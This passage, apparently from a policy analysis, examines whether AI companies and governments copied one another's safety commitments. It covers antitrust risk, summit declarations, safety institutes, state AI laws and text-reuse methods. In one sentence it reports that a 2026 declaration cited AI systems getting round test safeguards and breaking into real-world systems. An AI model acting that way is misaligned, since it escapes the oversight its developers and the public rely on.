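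An essay inviting rivals to coordinate, followed within a day by their public agreement, looks more like the letter to the distributors. But the distributors then did much of what the letter asked, while the AI companies only endorsed a proposal, part of which asked for the government's help. METR's figures show no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Private plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

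If the court found an agreement, safety might be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes a similar line from the complaint, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and, in his September essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety.

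The suit also affects how far researchers can trust the companies' explanations. A developer that says it can't slow down alone supports the plaintiffs' case that a slowdown would make sense only as part of a deal, while one that calls a step unilateral helps its own defence. Amodei was using that word before anyone sued, so the suit can't be his whole reason. OpenAI's November announcement tied its evaluators to the White House Accord and, as thezvi noticed, didn't mention Altman's reply to Amodei. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a promise it hadn't fully kept, but the lawsuit also gave it a reason to credit the White House rather than a rival.

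## The order in which governments made safety commitments

Governments don't risk an antitrust suit when they follow one another, and their leaders often say whose example they had in mind. They also leave a fuller record than companies do, including bills that changed before becoming law and declarations that some governments openly refused to sign. For state legislatures, this record makes it fairly easy to work out who could see whose choices. That is harder for international declarations, where even the list of signatories can be disputed.

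### Who signed which declaration

The signatories of five international declarations changed greatly from one declaration to the next. A dash means a country was not on the published list.

| Declaration | Date | Governments that signed | US | China | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
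| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, plus the EU and African Union bodies | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | – | – | – | – |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 6 or 9 countries | – | – | Disputed | Signed |

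In the cascade model, everyone decides whether to adopt the same option, and the record of earlier choices keeps growing. At the AI summits, each host wrote a new text and invited a different group, so the count of signatories restarted each time, and signing at Bletchley did not commit a government to anything in Paris.

The February 2025 AI Action Summit statement is the clearest case of governments declining to follow. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), China, France and India were among the 58 countries that signed. Britain refused to sign, although it had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul.

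The US and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit agreement, but they gave different reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address national security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation would hold the industry back. Britain apparently wanted a firmer text and the US a weaker one, or none. These stated reasons are weak evidence that Britain acted independently, since a government that was following an ally would be unlikely to say so, but nothing else in the record shows that Britain was following the US.

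The 58 signatures also aren't further endorsements of what the Bletchley signatories had agreed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", by which the organisers meant getting people to use AI. Adding up the signatures on all these texts therefore wouldn't measure support for any single commitment.

### A call from Finland and Norway

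The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The published text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing by companies before deployment and common standards from governments. It also calls on UN members to consider a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

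The declaration mentions recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. The same incidents shook OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that summer, and they look like a common shock to governments as well. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support in similar terms. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports his argument that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. If safeguards work better when more countries have them, his reason is a form of payoff interdependence, because other governments' support would have made Singapore's more worthwhile. He didn't cite another government's signature as evidence that the text was sound.

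Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the US and China were not among the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian text at launch, but cautions that not signing is different from opposing the principle. Seven weeks later, France held its own meeting and produced its own text, which cites the earlier one approvingly. President Macron may simply have preferred a declaration from a meeting he hosted, even if he agreed entirely with the earlier text.

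### Six signatures or nine

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, some by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry posted the next morning, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

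The three countries might have signed late, since the Canadian page describes the list as open and "being updated". But late signatures wouldn't explain why the Dutch list omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. Another possibility is that a Dutch official copied the list of participants by mistake. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, citing the French presidency, names the countries whose leaders took part as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. With France added, these are exactly the nine countries on the Dutch list.

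That isn't certain either. The Dutch copy of the text mentions "verification", as does the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian copy doesn't, so the Dutch may have had the later document. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) still counted six countries and ten companies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which sounds a little more like a participant than a signatory. It seems best to count six governments as confirmed and three as unconfirmed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the US is on neither list.

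The difference matters a lot when studying who followed whom. Nine governments besides the host took part in the meeting. The table uses the Canadian list.

| | Signed the Paris Call | Took part but did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| On the September list at launch | 5 (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway) | 0 |
| Not on the September list at launch | 0 | 4 (Japan, Sierra Leone, UK, US) |

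If five of the nine had signed at random, the chance of getting exactly the five from September would be 1 in 126. The most natural explanation is that these governments already agreed with the text and still did in Paris, so they didn't need to learn anything from one another's signatures. But the pattern is easy to overrate, because it comes from looking through the lists afterwards, and two of the five had written the September text. If the Dutch list is right, eight of the nine signed, including three that had not signed in September, and the pattern nearly disappears.

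### The companies in Paris

The ten companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only five had joined the Seoul commitments. Four of the ten are European, and a fifth, Hugging Face, has French founders, so the choice of host partly explains which companies are on the list.

Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed but had not signed the Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. As with the Dumfries House Principles, nothing suggests that companies were joining a single growing list.

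According to ABC Color, executives from only seven companies took part in the meeting, so at least three of the ten signatories signed without attending. Those companies would have had to rely on a draft, what the host told them or the names already attached. They are the most likely to have deferred to the others, though they may also have read the draft carefully and agreed with it.

The Call asks developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits evaluators can agree to this without changing its practices. Stanciuc notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it was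 weak. We can therefore infer little from a signature about the signatory's view of stricter terms.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to put AI near the top of the agenda. No agreement exists yet, but The National reports that the government hopes to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026.

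Only five of the G20's 19 member countries joined the September call at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Commission also joined, and the EU is a G20 member. The US, China, India, Japan and South Korea did not join at launch. A British text signed by several of the other G20 countries would be more informative than one signed only by the same governments. But a coalition of the willing is designed for those who already agree, and if Britain circulates the text only to sympathetic governments, a long list of signatures will mainly reflect its choice of whom to ask.

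### Institutes founded before meetings

Several governments have also set up public bodies to study and test advanced AI. Most used the name "AI safety institute".

| Government | Body | Founded or announced | Meeting that may explain the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | Launched November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| US | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
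| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Launched February 2024 | – |
| EU | AI Office | Established February 2024 | – |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Designated May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Launched November 2024 | First meeting of the institutes' network |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Launched November 2024 | First meeting of the institutes' network |
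| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Paris summit |
| France | INESIA | Established January 2025 | Paris summit |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | – |

The British and American announcements came within a week of each other, too close together for either government to have seen how the other's institute worked. Britain had also started earlier, since its institute grew out of a taskforce it had created that spring. Japan is more likely to have followed the others. It announced its institute in December 2023, a few weeks after the other two, and gave it the same English name. Neither of the earlier institutes had produced much by then, so Japan could have deferred to the decision to found them but could not have learned from their results.

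After May 2024, governments without an AI safety institute had another reason to found one. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to have such institutes work together, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco on 20 November. Canada launched its institute eight days before that meeting, and South Korea seven days after. France set up INESIA ten days before it hosted the Paris summit. As with the companies' safety policies in February 2025, scheduled meetings explain the timing better than the number of earlier adopters does.

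The institutes also have similar names but different structures and powers. Britain's hired a large technical staff to test models. Japan's mainly coordinates several ministries and agencies, and France linked existing organisations without creating a new legal entity. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre it already funded. The EU's AI Office helps enforce a law, which most of the others can't do. Governments that adapt an idea this much, like the hospitals that adapted quality management to their own wards, have probably thought about what they need. They may have chosen similar names to emulate one another, or just to help other members know which office to contact.

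In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons, rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both pioneers had dropped the word "safety" within about four months. The network also dropped it in December, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

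Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada kept the name "AI Safety Institute" after both pioneers had abandoned it, and Australia announced a new institute under that name that November. This suggests that these countries were not simply copying the pioneers, since copying would probably have led them to drop the name too. Australia had signed the statement of intent at Seoul and belonged to the network without having an institute, so its announcement is easier to explain as the late fulfilment of a promise than as a response to the latest trend. Britain may still have renamed its institute partly in response to the new administration in Washington, since it announced the change three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

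### How New York's bill came to resemble California's law

A government's change of position is much easier to see in US state laws. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 53 in September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, before New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had acted on the RAISE Act. Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in 2026.

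New York had therefore written down its own view before California's law existed, and revised it afterwards. This is about as close as the record comes to an experiment in which participants write down a guess, see someone else's, and can then change their own.

| | New York's bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | New York's law after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Same revenue and computing thresholds as California |
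| Safety framework | Write one and publish it with redactions | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

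New York moved to California's position, or close to it, on almost everything except the reporting deadline. It also created an office to oversee developers, which California had not done. Hochul's announcement described the law as building on California's framework and creating a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

This is good evidence that New York followed California, but it doesn't show that New York deferred to California's judgement about the risks. California's law did not take effect until January 2026, so Hochul had no results to learn from when she signed New York's. Her stated reason for using the same terms was uniformity, which lowers companies' compliance costs whether or not the terms are good.

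Developers had been asking for uniform rules for months, and the details of the amendments suggest that they also wanted weaker ones. A different threshold or a ban on some releases could force a company to run its business differently in New York, so aligning those provisions reduces the cost of complying with both laws. Lower fines don't reduce that cost, because a company that obeys the law pays nothing whether the maximum is $1 million or $30 million. Lobbying therefore explains the cut in penalties better than a wish for uniformity does. Hochul may also have come to think that the original fines were excessive.

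The reporting deadline fits this account. A company can comply with both states' rules by meeting the earlier deadline, so New York could keep its stricter rule without creating much conflict.

### The threat from Washington

Federal attempts to block state AI laws gave the states another reason to agree with one another. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to identify the most burdensome ones. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

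The usual argument for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is that companies can't cope with fifty different sets of rules. A state that adopts California's terms weakens that argument and makes those terms a more likely starting point for Congress. New York thus had a reason to copy California even if it believed its own bill was better, because a slightly worse law that stays in force may do more good than a better one that a court strikes down or Congress overrides.

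In his signing message for SB 53, Newsom said that if the federal government adopted standards at least as strong, California would need to align its law with them to spare companies duplicate requirements. California had no earlier state to follow when it developed the law, and learned from its own failed bill and advisers. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, based its main duties on their report.

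Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Its legislators could read two existing statutes and faced the same federal threat, and the largest developers were already complying with California's law. These conditions made another state law easier to pass and easier for industry to accept, whatever legislators concluded about the danger. The three state laws are therefore weaker evidence about the merits of their common provisions than three separate investigations would be. New York's original bill is in some ways more informative than the law that replaced it, because legislators wrote it before they could see what California would enact.

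### How European rules might spread

The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, before any of these states acted, which may suggest that they were following its example. While the Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) described two ways such influence could work. Companies could apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere (a *de facto* effect), or other governments could pass similar rules (a *de jure* effect).

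The de facto effect depends on costs. Suppose a company must build a compliant product for Europe, and a separate non-compliant version would earn it an extra $30 million a year elsewhere but cost $50 million to maintain. It will sell the European version everywhere, even if no other government acts. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be more likely when the EU market is large, EU rules are strict, EU regulators are competent, customers keep buying a product that becomes slightly more expensive or slightly worse, and separate versions are expensive.

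They describe four channels for the de jure effect, which match the explanations for adoption used so far fairly well:

| Channel | How EU rules reach another government | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | It expects the EU's rules to be good and suited to its own goals | Deference |
| Multilateralism | The EU shapes international standards that it then adopts | Coordination, with some pressure |
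| De facto effect | Its companies already comply, so a similar law costs them little, and they may lobby for it | Payoff interdependence |
| Conditionality | The EU offers trade or other benefits in return | Pressure |

Only the first channel involves treating the EU's choice as evidence. If a study found EU-style laws all over the world, any of the four channels could have produced them.

Siegmann and Anderljung are also cautious about inferring influence from similarity. They observe that US policy debates had begun to cover some of the same issues as the AI Act, but say it is unclear whether one caused the other. They note that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic may face similar pressures. They also suggest that a Chinese proposal on labelling AI-generated content might owe something to a Californian law, but add that they found no evidence of this. They find cases more convincing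 when somebody acknowledged the source. The people who wrote New Zealand's AI principles said that they drew on the EU's ethics guidelines, and a former Chinese vice-minister said that China had borrowed from European competition law.

### Whether governments followed Brussels

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or in managing workers, were especially likely to spread. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is probably the best example among national laws. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in much the same areas. But its maximum fine is about $20,000, while the EU's maximum fines can reach a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, and Korean legislators were working on AI bills before the EU finished its own. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties. The EU has since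 postponed its duties on high-risk systems, which weakens any de facto effect in the meantime because companies have less need to build the compliant product.

They expected the EU to have less influence on China than usual because Chinese regulators had already begun writing their own rules. That expectation has held up, as China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, before the EU's equivalent duties applied.

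They forecast that the EU was unlikely to influence US federal law, and that if it did, the influence would most likely come through the states. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for much the same. This similarity fits the forecast, but the timing fits it less well. Wiener announced the amendments that added these duties on 9 July 2025, the day before the European Commission published the final code. Californian officials could have read earlier drafts of the code, which had been public since the previous November, but Wiener credited the governor's experts. Both texts also drew on practices that developers had already written into their own policies, so this is another case of Galton's problem, with those policies as the common source.

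The one attempt to bring European rules into Californian law came from OpenAI, which wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is what Siegmann and Anderljung's third channel predicts, since a company that already meets one set of rules would rather not meet another. California didn't accept the European half of the proposal. SB 53 lets state officials recognise certain federal reporting rules in place of the state's own, but not the EU's.

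The EU may still have influenced California indirectly. Companies that had to prepare frameworks for Europe had less reason to fight a Californian law that required something similar. SB 53 did meet less resistance than SB 1047 had, though this may be entirely because SB 53 required much less. New York's governor named California as the model for her state's law.

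## What the wording and citations of later documents reveal

Few adopters say which earlier document they followed as openly as New York's governor did, but a later document may still show where its contents came from. Dates establish only that the adopter could have read an earlier text. If the two documents share a long passage word for word, that is good evidence that the adopter did read the earlier one, or that both took the passage from a third.

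Researchers compare documents by searching for shared wording, by checking whether each one contains certain provisions, and by counting the sources each one cites.

### Finding copied words and shared ideas

The simplest search looks for identical runs of words. One commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Seoul text contains the same 14-word phrase. Software that looks for shared ten-word phrases would count this as five matches, because a ten-word phrase can start at any of the first five words.

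Both documents list this practice third of eight, and the other seven also appear in the same order, so whoever drafted the Seoul text was almost certainly working from the White House list. The shared order is evidence about the drafter, but not about the sixteen companies that signed. Nine of them had already accepted the wording in Washington, and a host who wants quick signatures has good reason to reuse text that the companies' lawyers have cleared.

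A search for shared ten-word phrases can miss a copied sentence that has been lightly edited. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of commitments from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), an industry consortium. The first commitment begins "Establish safety teams or organizational structures and build safety and security risk management mechanisms". A revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), replaces both "safety" and "safety and security" with "security and safety". The longest run of words the two sentences share is seven, which is too short for the search to find.

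An alignment algorithm handles such edits better. The usual one, Smith-Waterman, comes from molecular biology, where researchers use it to match genetic sequences. It adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and finds the stretch of text with the highest total. If a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or gap subtracts 1, the seven-word run scores 14. The whole sentence, with twelve matches, two mismatches and two gaps, scores 20, so the algorithm treats it as one edited sentence.

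Neither search can find a paraphrased idea. The Seoul signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Chinese companies promised to "provide clear information about the model's capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". The two promises are nearly the same but have no two consecutive words in common.

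Researchers compare documents by coding them, which means writing a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document includes a promise to disclose a model's limitations, and answering them for every document. They can then measure how similar two documents are by dividing the number of provisions in both by the number in at least one, which gives the Jaccard similarity. Two policies with four provisions each, three of them shared, have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

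### Stock phrases and shared templates

Some shared wording is not evidence of copying because any drafter would use it. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) give the example of a New Jersey bill about health insurers and optometrists, whose standard opening could match ten or more words in bills from other states. They therefore lowered the score of any alignment (a pair of matching passages) whose vocabulary was common among other alignments. For instance, a score of 100 fell to 60 if the alignment's average similarity to a random sample of 1,000 others was 0.4.

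Some of the wording that AI policies share is stock phrasing. Microsoft's framework rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in its first Preparedness Framework. Microsoft may have taken them from OpenAI, its close partner, but the match is weak evidence of copying because the security industry has long rated software flaws on much the same scale.

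A common template causes a worse problem, because its wording can be quite distinctive. Suppose ten adopters each copy a paragraph from the same consultant. A comparison will find 45 pairs of matching documents, even though no adopter has read another's document. To show that one adopter copied from another, a researcher needs a match that the template can't explain, such as the same added sentence or the same mistake. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared errors in this way to work out which copy came from which.

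### How often the software is right

Linder and colleagues tested their method on about 500,000 bills that US state legislatures considered between 2008 and 2015. They aligned each bill with the 500 most similar ones, which produced about 225 million alignments. Only about 1.3 million of these scored above 100.

For one test, they used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, a non-partisan support organisation, groups bills by subject. They matched 1,000 bills from 34 tables to their data and checked whether a high alignment score predicted that two bills belonged to the same table, as 6% of pairs did. Predictions based on scores above 100 were usually right, but the method missed the great majority of pairs that belonged together. On a combined measure of both kinds of error, from 0 to 1 (best), guessing at random scored 0.06, a simple comparison of vocabulary scored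 0.15, and alignment scored 0.17, so taking word order into account helped surprisingly little.

A high score is thus much more informative than a low one. However, some of the "missed" pairs were probably never copies, because two legislators can write bills on the same subject without having seen each other's. These figures therefore aren't error rates for detecting copying.

Linder and colleagues also compared text reuse with the results of an earlier study that had used 35 years of adoption dates to infer which states tended to follow which. In one version of the analysis, total alignment scores were 46% higher for pairs of states that the earlier study had linked. The agreement between dates and wording is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a common source. If the same interest group sends a model bill to two states every few years, the states will adopt similar laws at similar times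 and in similar words.

### Guidance on AI in American schools

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a common source can matter. It collects the documents that the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico had published since 2023. These total 1,539 pages, and the longest has 408. Nobody required the departments to coordinate, and each could see what earlier ones had published.

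Two of the researchers independently answered 30 questions about each document and agreed on 86% of the answers. After settling their differences, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, answer the same questions. Its answers differed from theirs in 145 of 1,080 cases, and the researchers accepted its answer for 60 of these. At least 5% of the answers were therefore wrong even after two careful readers had agreed on them.

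The documents cover many of the same subjects, and all but one discuss data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias. A state's population, school spending and politics had almost no detectable relationship with what its guidance covered, except that states with more Native American pupils were more likely to mention tribal communities. We would expect roughly this pattern if education departments had deferred to one another. But federal law already requires schools to protect pupils' data, which is enough to explain why nearly every state mentions privacy. The coding also recorded only whether a document mentioned a subject, so a sentence on rural schools counted the same as a chapter.

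The citations point more to shared third parties than to other states:

| Source | Jurisdictions that cite it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| FERPA, a federal law on pupils' records | 29 |
| TeachAI, a non-profit initiative | 28 |
| US Department of Education | 28 |
| COPPA, a federal law on children's online privacy | 27 |
| At least one other state | 21 |
| Code.org, a non-profit | 16 |
| Digital Promise, a non-profit | 16 |

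The three non-profits aren't independent of one another. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI, and all three wrote TeachAI's toolkit for schools together. A state that cites all three has therefore largely consulted one group, though it may seem to have consulted more widely.

States cite one another 61 times, mostly citing a few early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. California was the second to publish, but only four states cite it, so publishing early wasn't enough to attract many citations. In 53 cases, the later state only lists the earlier document as a reference or resource. In the other eight, it says it took something specific. Wisconsin, for example, presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. At least four of these eight acknowledged borrowings are from Washington, and one of the researchers helped write Washington's guidance, so a second team should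 probably check that part of the coding.

States also copied text without making this obvious in their citations. Wyoming used text from TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents. That many could come from only about thirteen copied pages, since a 500-word page contains 491 ten-word phrases.

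Neighbouring states shared no more sources than distant ones did. Neighbours mattered for state lotteries because a lottery across the border takes money from a state, which another state's advice to teachers does not do. When the main reason to consult an earlier adopter is to save work, a distant state's document is as useful as a neighbour's.

Memon and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each document. Oregon published its guidance first, in August 2023, but they read the June 2026 version. Anything this version shares with other states' guidance could have spread from Oregon to those states or from them to Oregon.

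### Registers that look alike

Another weakness of provision coding is that documents with the same purpose tend to contain the same things. Many governments now publish registers of the AI systems they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, coded which of 23 kinds of information each register has a field for. Every register has fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one has a field for how people can appeal against a decision.

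The average Jaccard similarity across 120 pairs of registers was 0.53. Two registers that each contained 12 of the 23 items, chosen at random, would score about 0.35. The registers resemble one another more than they would by chance, but some items are so obvious that officials would include them without having seen another country's register.

Das and Guha then checked whether registers that governments created at about the same time were similar. The average similarity was 0.540 for pairs of registers created within two years of each other and 0.504 for other pairs. They estimate that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. They found no clear regional grouping either. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most similar pair, but Mexico's was almost as similar to a European one.

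Governments may have influenced one another despite these results. The test compares registers by how close together they appeared, so a country that copied a five-year-old register would make a pattern harder to detect. Even a clear cluster would not have shown that governments followed one another, since similar registers could reflect similar administrative problems or the limited number of ways to describe an AI system. Das and Guha warn that clustering can't show whether officials learned from other countries, competed with them or gave in to pressure. To identify a cause, they say, researchers need evidence of a relationship between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

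### What frontier safety policies have in common

Developers' safety policies raise the same difficulty, with the Seoul text as the most obvious common source. METR coded twelve policies for nine elements in December 2025:

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | – |
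| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The three elements in every policy would appear in almost any corporate risk policy, and they are easy for a company to promise. Companies differ more on the elements that could stop them from building or releasing a model.

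Eight of the nine elements have some counterpart in the Seoul text, so a signatory could have included them because it had promised to, without reading another company's policy. The exception is testing designed to draw out everything a model can do, which the Seoul text doesn't mention. The first three policies include it, as do four later ones, from Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Those four companies are more likely than the others to have read the earlier policies closely, though they could also have found the element in METR's August 2024 list.

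Some company policies depart from the Seoul text. Naver and Cohere had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found no capability thresholds in their policies, so the two companies weren't just filling in a template. Cohere's policy concentrates on risks such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which matter more to the businesses that buy its models than biological weapons do.

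Nearly all the policies list biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers. Only about half cover the automation of AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's list manipulation or persuasion.

Policies given the same code can also set quite different tests. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. Meta's depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of several specified threats. Each company had to choose a baseline, which suggests they did more than adopt the general idea of a threshold. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds", on the other hand, is very close to Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels". Amazon may well have borrowed the label and still worked out its own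 thresholds.

METR compared current versions of the policies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all revised theirs since the later adopters published. Finding out what Amazon could have copied in February 2025 requires comparing its policy with the versions available then.

### The Chinese commitments and the Seoul text

The seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed their commitments about seven months after the Seoul summit. Singer (2025) compares their text with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He finds similar promises on red-teaming (having experts attack a model to expose its weaknesses), transparency and safety research. Because the specific promises are alike and the language is sometimes identical,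 he sees good reasons to believe that the Seoul commitments "directly inspired" the Chinese text.

He is probably right, but many of the shared promises also appear in the White House's list of eight, which the Seoul drafters had reused. The Chinese drafters could have taken those from either document. The promises that the Chinese text shares with Seoul but not with the White House list are better evidence. Both texts ask companies to manage risks throughout a system's life cycle and to assign responsibility for safety within the company. These are also standard advice in risk management, though, so they don't prove that the Chinese drafters used the Seoul text.

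Translation makes the wording harder to interpret. A translator who knew the Seoul text might have borrowed its English phrases for ideas that the Chinese authors had reached by themselves. Translation can also hide a resemblance. The Chinese original of the 2025 version promises to "publicly disclose" a model's functions, applicable fields and limitations, which is closer to Seoul's "publicly report" than the official English is. The change from "safety" to "security and safety" in the English text may not reflect a change in policy, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both.

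The two texts differ most on red lines, the thresholds for intolerable risk that the Seoul text requires. The Chinese text calls only for "realistic safety risk baselines". It covers data and infrastructure protection in more detail and calls for safety measures when companies release open-source models, where Chinese developers are especially strong. Singer suggests that China's government wanted AI to boost the economy and might have found red lines too restrictive. The 2025 version added commitments to cooperate internationally and guard against misuse in high-risk areas, but it still set no red lines.

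The Chinese commitments never mention Seoul, so a count of citations would find no connection. Singer says China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, because a policy has more legitimacy at home if it has Chinese roots. If that happened here, the drafters would have had a reason to leave Seoul out even if they had read the Seoul text carefully. Education departments, by contrast, have an incentive to cite respected organisations, because doing so makes their advice to schools look better.

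In this case, direct evidence of contact also exists. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Zhipu signed there. MLex (2025) reported in February that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul list, two months after they signed the Chinese one. So three of the seventeen companies signed both texts. But the industry alliance works under the guidance of a government ministry, and the wording would be the same whether a company signed such a body's text out of deference, under pressure or because it agreed.

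### Copying after careful thought

Wyoming's guidance contains passages copied word for word from TeachAI's template, and it credits groups of people with preparing the document. The copied passages prove that Wyoming had the template, but not that it skipped its own assessment. The groups may have debated the template at length and concluded that they couldn't improve on it, or they may have approved it quickly.

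Clauses that don't suit the adopter are somewhat better evidence that it copied a commitment without much thought. If a company that makes only text models promised to label the audio it generates, probably no one there would have thought much about the clause. But its lawyers might have kept it on purpose, in case the company later moved into audio.

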